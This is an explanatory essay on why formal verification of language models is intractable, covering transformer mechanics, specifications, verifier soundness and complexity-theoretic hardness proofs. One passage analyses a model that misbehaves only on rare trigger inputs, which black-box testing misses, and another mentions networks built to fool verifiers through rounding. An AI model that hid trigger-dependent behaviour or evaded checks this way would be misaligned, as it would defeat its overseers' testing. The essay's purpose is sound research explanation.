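# Formal verification of language model decisions: why it is intractable, and what explanation methods can claim

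## What verifying a language model's decision would mean

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a system behaves as required on every input in a stated set. Engineers use it on microprocessors, cryptographic code and flight software, where one missed case can be very expensive or fatal. A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose constants come from training, that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. People ask such models for medical and legal advice, so there is reason to want the same kind of proof for them, but no known method produces one for a complete large language model. Developers and researchers mostly offer explanations instead, such as scores for the words that mattered, diagrams of internal components, or explanations generated by the model itself. Judging these substitutes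 requires knowing what a proof would establish.

Suppose a clinic uses a language model to suggest medication, and the model must never recommend a drug that the prompt lists as an allergy. In a typical prompt, a patient has a sinus infection, is allergic to amoxicillin, and wants to know what to take.

### From prompt to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes a whole sequence at once. A fixed procedure first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words and word fragments such as "cious", "ing" and "pre" (Phuong and Hutter, 2022, *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*). For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of learned numbers (often several thousand), and combines it with information about the token's position in the text.

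The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between positions. From each token's current vector the layer computes three new ones by matrix multiplication: a query, a key and a value. In the notation of Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, the score between token i and token j is the product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the vectors' length. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

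weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i, k))

Token i then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. In a text-generating model, the sum includes only token i and the tokens before it. This is the step that lets the word "amoxicillin" in the allergy list affect the position where the answer begins.

The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The textbook function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero; many recent models use a smoother curve. Each number that goes through the function belongs to one unit, and a ReLU unit is active when its number is positive. The layer adds the results of both parts to its input vector.

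After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. That completes one forward pass. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes. The program can either always take the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that the forward computation is deterministic and only the draw is random.

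The procedure a language model follows is easy to write down. Phuong and Hutter fit a complete GPT-style model, including its training and use, into fewer than 50 lines of pseudocode. The model is hard to understand because of the billions of learned numbers that the procedure multiplies.

### Three meanings of "decision path"

Someone who asks for the decision path behind the clinic's answer might want the arithmetic trace, which is every multiplication and addition of the run in order. They might want the activation pattern, meaning which units were active and where the attention weights were large. Or they might want reasons that a person would accept, such as "it avoided amoxicillin because the patient is allergic to it". The activation pattern is a summary that anyone can read off the trace. In a network built only from ReLU units, it is a very informative summary, because once the pattern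 is fixed the rest of the computation is linear. Reasons can't be read off the trace in this way, because it contains only arithmetic.

The trace is easy to compute. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) note in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that a forward pass takes time polynomial in the size of the model and the length of the text, since each attention head does work that grows with the square of the length. Recording the numbers as the model computes them adds little beyond storage.

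Replaying a run exactly takes more care, because computers round numbers. In double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1, so the order of a sum affects its result. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the lengths of the other requests can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts alongside varying other requests and got the same generated text only 52.59% of the time. In one of their runs, on a single request, a small change in a logit at the 280th step, from 24.625 to 24.5, reversed the order of two candidate tokens, and the texts diverged from there. Most such differences probably matter little to the user, since in a test with 188 requests for software function calls, the batch changed the resulting call in two.

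This is a largely solved engineering problem. Qi and colleagues raised agreement to 100% by fixing the shape of the computation that each protected request goes through, and the faster of their two schemes added only 0.5–0.8% delay. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, went further with machine-checked proofs that their serving software returns bit-for-bit identical logits for the same prompt however the server schedules the work. The logits matched in all 5,488 comparisons they ran. The "deterministic" modes of two established serving programs were less consistent. Three of four configurations matched in every comparison on one Llama model, and none did on a Gemma model.

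A formally verified language model server already exists, in a sense, but the verified property is repeatability. Qin and colleagues are explicit that determinism is not functional correctness. If their server recommended amoxicillin to the allergic patient, it would repeat that recommendation every time it was given the same input. People who call the verification of language models intractable must mean proving something about all the runs that nobody has made, since following one run is routine.

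### Stating the rule

A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the standard form, a pair of conditions (Φ, Ψ). The network N meets the specification if Ψ(N(x)) holds for every input x that satisfies Φ(x). For amoxicillin, Φ would be "the prompt lists amoxicillin as an allergy" and Ψ would be "the answer does not recommend amoxicillin". The clinic's full rule consists of one such pair for every drug it stocks.

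Verifiers usually look for a counterexample, an input that satisfies Φ and whose output violates Ψ. If none exists, the rule holds. Sälzer and colleagues take this approach to a very similar rule, that a model may accept a text only if certain keywords are always followed by permitted values. They ask whether the model accepts any text that breaks this pattern. Determining whether any input makes a given network produce a given output is a satisfiability problem.

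The terms in this notation are hard to define. Someone has to decide whether a prompt that lists "penicillin" also covers amoxicillin, which is a kind of penicillin, whether a patient's report of hives after her last antibiotic counts as listing an allergy, and whether "many doctors would prescribe amoxicillin here" counts as a recommendation. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier. Writing down exactly when a picture shows a dog is extremely hard, and anyone who could do it would probably not need the network. Properties such as robustness and fairness are easier to formalise. Using a language model to translate the requirements from English does not remove the problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translation of requirements into formal language mostly gets the syntax right but often gets the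 meaning wrong. A proof cannot catch that error because verification "says nothing about whether the specification captures what the author meant" (Amster, 2026, *claimcheck*).

A specification also needs a declared domain, which is the set of inputs the claim covers. If the clinic's staff fill in a form with one of 40 complaints and one of 500 allergies, and the software builds the prompt from that, there are 20,000 possible prompts. With greedy decoding and repeatable arithmetic, the clinic could prove the claim by running all of them and checking every answer. The proof would no longer apply if someone added a free-text box to the form.

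Properties differ in how much of the domain they cover, and a local property covers only the inputs near one given input. The most studied local property is local robustness. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a classifier as the requirement that every input within distance ε of a reference input get the same label as the reference. For the clinic, the property could require the model to give the same recommendation for a single prompt and every version of it with up to two misspelt words. Because robustness compares the model's answers only with its own answer to the original prompt, a model that recommends amoxicillin to the allergic patient in every version satisfies the property even though the recommendation is wrong.

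A global property, such as the allergy rule, covers the whole declared domain. Global robustness is also a global property. Fukuda and colleagues define it as requiring that a chosen output differ by at most δ between any two inputs in the region that lie within ε of each other. Neither input is fixed, which makes global robustness harder to prove than local robustness.

### What a verifier can answer

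A verifier takes a network and a specification and returns true, false or unknown. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the usual definitions, under which a verifier is sound if every property it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every true property. For the clinic, soundness protects patients, because a sound verifier never clears a model that would recommend a listed drug for some input in the domain.

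Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Szász and colleagues observe that a program that searches for bad prompts for an hour and answers "true" if it finds none is complete, because it will never find a bad prompt where none exists. It is not sound, however, since it can miss a bad prompt and answer "true" for a dangerous model. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute a range that certainly contains every output the network can produce, and usually some that it cannot. If the only forbidden outputs in that range are ones the network cannot produce, the verifier raises a false alarm, which one can expose by running the network on the suspect input.

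A verifier that is sound in theory can still be wrong about a deployed network, because it reasons about an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed one rounds. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave well in the ideal version but change behaviour depending on the order or precision of the machine's arithmetic, and every verifier they tested missed the change. An attacker has to build such a network deliberately, so this is no reason to think that ordinary rounding invalidates most proofs. Still, a certificate, the checkable record of a proof, should specify the arithmetic it covers.

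### Testing, verifying and explaining

The clinic could test its model by sending it 10,000 prompts that mention allergies and reading the answers. A single bad answer would refute the rule. If every answer were good, the results would be evidence about those prompts and, if the clinic chose them well, about how often the model fails on similar ones. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) stresses that a test checks one specific input, whereas verification covers every input in a region. Verification would therefore rule out bad answers even on prompts that nobody thought to try.

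An explanation, by contrast, is an account of why the model gave its answer. Most explanations of language models are post-hoc, meaning that someone produces them after training, using a method that is not part of the model's own computation. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the computation that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing a person finds the explanation, whether or not it is faithful.

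Suppose the model recommends doxycycline to the patient, and an explanation attributes this to her amoxicillin allergy. A doctor would find the explanation plausible, but it would be unfaithful if the model recommends doxycycline for every sinus infection, regardless of allergies. Such a model would endanger the next patient, who is allergic to doxycycline. One can test for this by changing the listed allergy and checking whether the answer changes, though such tests have their own weaknesses. Even a faithful explanation of this answer would not prove the rule, because it describes only one run. To support a general claim, an explanation must also hold over a domain of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) makes this distinction for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that supposedly carry out some behaviour. A circuit can match the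 full network on every sampled input and stop matching after a tiny change to one of them.

### Measuring how hard a proof is

"Intractable" is a technical term from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with n, the length of the problem's description. Here the description is the network together with the specification. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³, and in exponential time if the number grows like 2ⁿ. At n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

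NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. One such problem is whether some prompt of at most 500 tokens makes this model break the allergy rule. The offending prompt is the evidence, and running the model on it is the check. Finding the prompt may be far harder than checking it, and a "no" may not have any short evidence. NEXPTIME is the corresponding class when the evidence may be exponentially long and the check may take exponential time. EXPSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with exponential memory, however long it takes. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly, even with unlimited time and memory.

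A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the one in "complete verifier". Sälzer and colleagues proved that satisfiability for transformers ranges from NP-complete to undecidable, depending on the assumptions. Such results describe the worst case over all networks of some type, so they don't establish how hard the question is for the particular model the clinic bought.

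## Why checking every input or every path is out of reach

The size of language models is the usual reason for thinking that nobody can verify them, but it doesn't by itself show that complete verification is infeasible. The argument from size has two premises: a model can receive too many prompts for anyone to run them all, and too many different things can happen inside it for anyone to examine each one. Both are roughly true, though the second needs some correction. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports that sound verification of these models is "generally considered infeasible due to model scale", but also proves something about models with up to 70 billion parameters (learned numbers).

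### Counting the prompts

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a maximum text length of 1,024 tokens (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). Any token can appear in any position, so there are 50,257ⁿ prompts of n tokens. A computer running a million prompts a second would get through the 2.5 billion two-token prompts in 42 minutes, but the three-token prompts would take four years and the four-token prompts about 200,000 years. There are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, the length of a short sentence, and about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ prompts of 1,024 tokens. Even at a billion billion prompts a second, the ten-token prompts would take about 3 × 10²¹ years.

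Most of these prompts are gibberish, but excluding those still leaves too many to check. If only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible prompts of 100 tokens. The clinic can run all 20,000 prompts that its form produces, but adding a free-text box that holds ten tokens would multiply that number by 10⁴⁷.

Current models accept far longer texts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a 2026 model whose weights anyone can download, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens and accepts prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens. The number of possible full-length prompts has about 5.5 million digits.

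### What a checker can learn from answers alone

A checker that sends prompts and reads answers, without looking at the weights, treats the model as a black box. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of queries such a checker needs grows, in the worst case, in proportion to the number of prompts in the domain.

A checker that relies on a model's answers can reliably certify that the model obeys the allergy rule only by sending it all N prompts in the domain. Suppose model A obeys the rule on every prompt, and the checker sends it fewer than N. Model B is identical to A except on one prompt the checker did not send, where B recommends the drug the patient is allergic to. B would have given the checker the same answers as A, so the checker must return the same verdict for both. Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers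 doesn't help, because those answers are the same too. A verdict of "true" would be wrong about B, and any other verdict would fail to certify A.

This limit applies to proving a rule, not refuting one, and only to verifiers that are both sound and complete. Agarwal and colleagues state it for any sound black-box verifier, but that is too broad, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and sends no queries.

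Random sampling runs into a statistical version of the same problem. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves differently only on certain trigger inputs, which turn up in an evaluation with probability ε. A test with m independent random prompts includes at least one trigger with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ. If one prompt in a million is a trigger, the clinic's test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including one, and it would take about three million prompts to raise the chance to 95%. The paper also proves that for at least one of the two models, any estimate of the risk in deployment has an expected error of at least

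(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

where δL measures how much riskier the unsafe model is in use. Better statistics cannot get below this bound, because when no trigger appears in the sample, the two models produce the same data.

Both results depend on the checker knowing only the model's answers, so it can never rule out model B, though it might if it knew more. For example, if a checker knew that a model's output was a linear function of d numbers plus a constant, d + 1 well-chosen queries would determine the output everywhere. Someone who has the weights knows much more than that, since A and B must have different weights. Agarwal and colleagues infer from the query limit that verification over all texts up to a given length is infeasible even for modest lengths. That follows for an outsider who can only send prompts, but not for the developer or anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

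### Counting the patterns inside

A checker with access to the weights could go through activation patterns instead of prompts. A pure ReLU network is linear once the pattern is fixed, so linear programming can efficiently determine whether any input with that pattern breaks the rule, provided the rule is a linear condition on the outputs. One pattern can cover infinitely many inputs, such as all the slightly altered versions of an image. Checking every pattern would be a complete verification, so the number of patterns matters.

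GPT-2's configuration file on Hugging Face lists 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. The feed-forward part of each layer is four times as wide, according to *Step 01* of Modular's programming tutorial, so each token passes through 3,072 units per layer and 36,864 in total. If every unit were an on/off switch, a single token could produce up to 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ patterns, or about 10¹¹⁰⁹⁷.

Numbers like this are upper limits, though people sometimes quote them as the number of cases a checker would face. Each text prompt produces one pattern, so the patterns that occur can't outnumber the prompts. Ten-token prompts can produce at most 10⁴⁷ patterns, and full-length prompts at most 10⁴⁸¹⁴, which is still far below the upper limit. The upper limit is relevant only to claims about continuous inputs, such as every small change to an embedding.

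Even with continuous inputs, networks tend to use few of their possible patterns. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that in a ReLU network with random weights, under mild conditions, the average number of patterns per unit volume of input space is at most

(T × number of units)ᵈ / d!

where d is the number of input dimensions and T is a constant. The number of layers does not appear in the formula. They also trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the patterns on flat, two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count started near the predicted value, half the square of the number of units, and changed little during training. For a network with three layers of 20 units, the prediction is 1,800 patterns, compared with a ceiling of 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸.

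That is encouraging for a two-dimensional slice, but d is an exponent, and a single GPT-2 token has 768 dimensions. With GPT-2's numbers and T set to one, the formula gives about 10¹⁶²³. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, so this only roughly indicates the scale, but it suggests that "surprisingly few" patterns can still be far too many to list. Researchers have made exact counts only for very small networks. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) counts the linear regions of digit-recognition networks with 22 units. A linear region is an area of input space in which the network computes a single linear function. Serra and Ramalingam called full enumeration "prohibitive" in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) and instead estimated the number by sampling patterns.

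There is also a more basic problem with counting paths through a language model, which is that most of its parts have no switches. GPT-2's units use a smooth curve called GELU. Kimi K3 uses another smooth function, SiTU, which *GC-MoE K3* (2026) writes as

φ(g, u) = [4 tanh(g/4) σ(g)] × [25 tanh(u/25)]

where g and u are two numbers computed from the layer's input, tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and σ is a similar curve between 0 and 1. When g is −10, the first bracket is about −0.0002, so the unit is nearly off, but there is no point at which it switches off. Softmax attention has no branches either, because it gives every token it covers a weight above zero. For these parts of the network, the "number of paths" is an analogy.

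Kimi K3 does have one component that branches. In 92 of its 93 layers, the feed-forward part consists of many small networks called experts. For each token, a router scores 896 experts and runs the 16 highest-scoring ones, along with two that always run. A tiny change in one score can replace one expert with another. There are about 7 × 10³³ ways to choose 16 experts out of 896, or about 10³¹¹⁵ combinations for one token over all 92 layers. As with GPT-2, the number of possible prompts limits how many of these combinations can occur.

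| | GPT-2 small | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 50,257 | about 160,000 |
| Maximum length in tokens | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Prompts of ten tokens | about 10⁴⁷ | about 10⁵² |
| Prompts of maximum length | about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ | a number with 5.5 million digits |
| Feed-forward units run per token | 36,864 | about 5.1 million |
| Patterns per token if units were switches | up to about 10¹¹⁰⁹⁷ | up to a number with 1.5 million digits |

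Moonshot AI's newer *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has 2.8 trillion total parameters, the same as Kimi K3, so nothing suggests that parameter counts are about to shrink.

### Proofs that do not enumerate

Large numbers of inputs are normal in formal verification. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸, which is more than the number of eight-token prompts for GPT-2 small. Nobody could test them all, yet the proof that the circuit works is short. At each position, the circuit takes one bit from each number, a and b, and a carry c from the position to its right. It outputs a sum bit s and a new carry c′. There are eight combinations of a, b and c, and one can check by hand that in each of them

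a + b + c = s + 2c′

If we multiply the equation for each position by its place value (1, 2, 4 and so on) and add up all 64 equations, the intermediate carries cancel. This leaves an equation in which the output, including the last carry, equals the sum of the two numbers. Eight checks and some algebra therefore cover every input. The same proof works for numbers of any length, so it covers infinitely many inputs.

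The same kind of proof works for a very large language model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. In its SiTU formula, the first bracket always lies between −4 and 4 and the second between −25 and 25, so no SiTU unit can output a number larger than 100 in absolute value, whatever the prompt. This bound doesn't help the clinic, because it has nothing to do with drugs. But it covers the same number of prompts as the clinic's rule, so something other than the number of prompts must make that rule hard to verify.

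Wadhwa and colleagues prove bounds on how likely a model is to give an acceptable answer to one prompt when a program draws each token at random, which is closer to what a user would want to know. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens. Their method repeatedly takes the most probable answer it has not yet processed. If the answer is unfinished, one forward pass gives the probabilities of all its possible next tokens. If it is finished, a fixed test classifies it as acceptable or not. Suppose the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 93%, and the unacceptable ones 2%. The true probability of an acceptable answer must then be between 93% and 98%, even though the method has examined only a tiny fraction of the possible answers.

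In tests for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic text on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the method certified as risky up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sound sampling-based method did with the same budget. Each bound holds for only one prompt, and it can be slow to tighten when answers are long. If a model gives each token of its most likely 200-token answer a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of less than one in a billion, so the method may need to go through an enormous number of answers before their combined probability is large enough to give a useful bound.

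### The missing premise

The argument from size is valid only with the added premise that no general shortcut exists. Such a shortcut would be a method that decides, for every network and every rule of the relevant kind, whether the rule holds, and that always takes much less work than checking the possibilities one by one. Counting prompts or patterns can't show that no such method exists, because the adder has a vast number of inputs and an easy proof. Support for the premise has to come from complexity theory, whose hardness theorems for neural networks rest on assumptions of their own.

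Even with that premise, the conclusion is about the worst case, and the clinic only needs a shortcut for its own network and rule. The adder has such a shortcut because an engineer designed it position by position and gave each part a known job, so the proof can follow the design. Training produces weights but no comparable description of what each part does, so a verifier would have to discover one. Nobody has found a description that could be used to prove a rule like the clinic's for a complete large language model, but the model's size doesn't rule one out.

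## What complexity theory has proved about verifying neural networks and transformers

Theorems support the premise that no general shortcut exists, and most of them rely on reductions. A reduction is a fast procedure that turns every instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. It shows that B is at least as hard as A, because a fast method for B would also give a fast method for A. In the basic theorem about neural networks, A is a logic puzzle for which nobody has found a fast general method in over fifty years, and B is the question of whether any input makes a given network produce a given output.

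### From a logic puzzle to a network

The puzzle, 3-SAT, consists of clauses that each join three statements with "or". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The following example comes, with its variables renamed, from *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* by Sälzer and Lange (2022):

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

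Making A true and the other variables false satisfies all three clauses. A person can find this solution by hand because four variables have only 16 possible assignments, but 300 variables have about 10⁹⁰. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

To turn the formula into a network, we give each variable an input (a, b, c and d), where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Small pieces of network, which the literature calls gadgets, do the logic:

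NOT(x) = 1 − x

OR(x, y, z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z)

AND(x, y, z) = x + y + z

If all three inputs of OR are 0, the ReLU unit outputs 1 and OR outputs 0. If at least one input is 1, the number inside the ReLU is zero or negative, so the unit outputs 0 and OR outputs 1. AND simply counts how many clauses are true. The whole network computes

y = OR(a, b, c) + OR(1 − a, b, 1 − c) + OR(1 − b, c, d)

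With a = 1 and the other inputs at 0, every clause contributes 1, so y is 3. With a = c = 1 and b = d = 0, all three inputs of the second OR are 0, so y is 2. As long as the inputs are 0 or 1, the network can output 3 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

But a network accepts any real numbers as inputs. If every input is ½, the three values in each clause add up to 1½, so every OR outputs 1 and y reaches 3. This happens for every formula, including the unsatisfiable ones, so the reduction needs one more gadget to detect such inputs:

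BOOL(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

BOOL outputs 0 when x is 0 or 1 and a nonzero number for every other x (for ½, it outputs −½). The verifier must now decide whether some input makes y equal to 3 and all four BOOL outputs equal to 0. Such an input exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and building the network takes little more work than writing the formula down.

Guy Katz and colleagues published the first version of this proof in 2017, alongside the Reluplex verifier, but their BOOL gadget did not work. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) pointed out that the gadget's output stays within the permitted range for every input between 0 and 1, so it would have accepted the all-½ input. Katz and colleagues fixed this slightly differently in a longer version of their paper.

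The other half of the claim, that the problem belongs to NP, also had a gap. A suitable input is evidence for a "yes", but inputs are real numbers, and nobody had ruled out that the only suitable ones take far too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange used the activation pattern as evidence instead, since linear programming can check a single pattern efficiently. The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLU units. A network with k of them has at most 2ᵏ patterns to try, so if k stays below some fixed number, the problem takes polynomial time, however large the rest of the network is.

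### Simpler networks and tolerance for error

One might hope that the difficulty disappears for simpler networks. Sälzer and Lange showed that a single hidden layer is already enough for NP-hardness. Their one-layer network requires inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

y = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ ReLU(1 − the sum of a clause's three values)

The first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. Two ReLU units produce each absolute value. With n variables, y can reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. A formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses needs 6,000 ReLU units, less than a sixth of the feed-forward units that GPT-2 small runs for each token. The problem remains NP-hard even for networks whose weights take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

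Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) explain in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that verification is still NP-complete even if the verifier may be wrong by a small amount ε. The one-layer network can be used to show why. Suppose that the formula is unsatisfiable and that each clause has three different variables. If each number in an input is rounded to the nearer of 0 and 1, at least one clause is false. Let s be the sum of that clause's three values before rounding. Its three inputs are a total distance of s from 0 or 1, which lowers the first sum by s, and the clause itself subtracts at least 1 − s. Therefore y is at most n/2 − 1, whereas it reaches n/2 for a satisfiable formula. A verifier that estimated the largest possible y with an error of up to 0.4 would still solve 3-SAT.

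For networks with certain smooth functions, including tanh and the sigmoid (the S-shaped curves in Kimi K3's SiTU units), nobody knows whether exact verification is decidable. Isac and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to a question the logician Alfred Tarski raised in the 1950s, which is whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that with a tolerance δ, verification is decidable but still NP-complete for networks six units wide with tanh units, sigmoid units or the GELU units of GPT-2. The verifier then has to tell apart only two cases: some output comes within δ of the forbidden region, or every output stays more than 2δ away.

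### Transformers that read texts of any length

The ReLU networks above have a fixed number of inputs, whereas a transformer can, in principle, read a text of any length. Sälzer and colleagues studied encoders, transformers that read a whole text and return a value instead of writing a continuation. An encoder accepts a text if that value is 1. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every encoder in an idealised class, whether it accepts at least one text.

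The proof is a reduction from a tiling game. The player has a finite set of tile types, with rules about which tiles may go next to each other in a row and which may go directly below which. The player arranges tiles in a staircase, with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on. The game specifies the first and last tiles, and the player chooses the number of rows. No algorithm can decide, for every set of tiles and rules, whether the player can complete a staircase. Roughly, this is because each row can represent a computer's memory at one moment, and the vertical rules can force the next row to represent its memory one step later. A completed staircase then corresponds to a program that eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always tell whether a program stops.

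To give a staircase to a transformer, one writes its rows one after another as a text:

t₁ | t₂ t₃ | t₄ t₅ t₆ | t₇ t₈ t₉ t₁₀

The bars are only for readability. A tile at position k has its right-hand neighbour at position k + 1, unless it is the last tile in its row. If it is in row r, the tile below it is at position k + r. For example, t₅ is in row 3, so the tile below it is t₈.

For any set of tiles, Sälzer and colleagues construct an encoder with four layers. The first two compute each token's row and column. In the third, three attention heads retrieve the previous tile, the next tile and the tile below. The feed-forward part of that layer then marks any broken rule. The last layer collects the marks at the final position. The encoder accepts a text exactly when the text describes a valid staircase, so an algorithm that could decide whether such an encoder accepts at least one text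 would also decide the tiling game.

The encoders are idealised in two ways. Their attention uses hardmax, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring positions, while real models use softmax. They also compute without rounding, using position numbers that grow with the text. The second idealisation can be relaxed, because the problem stays undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

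Replacing hardmax with softmax does not make the problem decidable. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, proved undecidability for softmax transformers with just two attention layers and no information about word order. If all the scores are equal, softmax gives each token the same weight, so the result of attention reveals what fraction of the text each kind of token makes up. The transformer can then test whether these counts satisfy an equation such as

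(number of a's)² = 2 × (number of b's)² + 1

A text with three a's and two b's passes this test. The transformer accepts some text exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1900, David Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation has such a solution, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists. According to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), the case of single-layer softmax transformers is still open.

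### Limited length and limited precision

The clinic's model has a maximum text length and rounds its numbers, and either restriction alone makes the problem decidable. If texts have at most n tokens, a program can in principle try them all. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer and colleagues showed that the problem with a length limit is NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete, depending on how n is encoded.

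This is because complexity theory measures work relative to the length of the problem's description. In unary notation, a limit of 1,000 tokens is written as 1,000 strokes, so an accepted text is no longer than the description of the limit and can serve as short evidence. In binary, Kimi K3's limit of 1,048,576 tokens takes only 21 digits, so an accepted text may be exponentially longer than the description of the limit. The choice of notation doesn't change the model, the set of possible texts, or the work needed to check a particular model.

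If the text can be any length but the transformer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, its attention can distinguish only a limited number of situations. Any sufficiently long text therefore contains passages that can be cut without changing the output. So if the transformer accepts some text, it also accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the transformer's size. The problem is decidable because a program can stop searching at that length, but Sälzer and colleagues proved that it is still NEXPTIME-hard. Ordinary networks also remain hard to verify when numbers are rounded. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reports a result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification in fixed-width arithmetic is PSPACE-complete when the rules concern individual bits. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, including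 all of NP.

*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves an even higher lower bound for a simpler model, the unique-hard-attention transformer. Each of its attention heads selects exactly one position, either the leftmost or the rightmost of those with the highest score. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text (the emptiness problem) is EXPSPACE-complete. So is deciding whether two of them accept the same texts (the equivalence problem), as a clinic might want to do with the old and new versions of a model. The lower bound holds even if the transformer uses only whole numbers of a fixed size.

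The proof relies on small transformers that reject everything except extremely long texts. The paper first builds one with a four-bit counter, which accepts only texts of the form

0000 x₁ # 0001 x₂ # 0010 x₃ # … # 1111 x₁₆ #

where each x is one of three letters and only certain letters may follow one another. At each #, an attention head selects the previous # and compares the two binary numbers. The second number is one more than the first if a single 0 has become 1, all the bits to its right have changed from 1 to 0, and all the bits to its left are the same (as in 0011 and 0100). Another head compares each letter with the one before it. An accepted text has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols in total. Each further bit makes the transformer only slightly larger but doubles the number of blocks, so with 40 bits the shortest accepted text has about 4.6 × 10¹³ symbols.

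Bergsträßer and colleagues then place many of these sequences end to end as the rows of a grid, with the binary numbers as column labels. For each cell, a head selects the most recent earlier cell with the same label, which is the one directly above, so the transformer can also enforce vertical rules, as in the tiling game. With n-bit labels, each row has 2ⁿ cells, enough to hold a second counter with 2ⁿ bits. With ten-bit labels, the second counter has 1,024 bits and runs through about 10³⁰⁸ values, each in its own row. A transformer of modest size can use such rows to check the run of any program that needs exponential memory, which makes the emptiness problem EXPSPACE-hard.

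### Networks that run in a loop

A small network can also carry out long computations if its output is fed back in as its next input, as control systems often do. Bournez and colleagues studied whether, in ReLU networks with only four units per layer, some starting point in a given region ever leads to a forbidden region. The problem is NP-complete if the limit on the number of rounds is written in unary, NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary, and undecidable if there is no limit.

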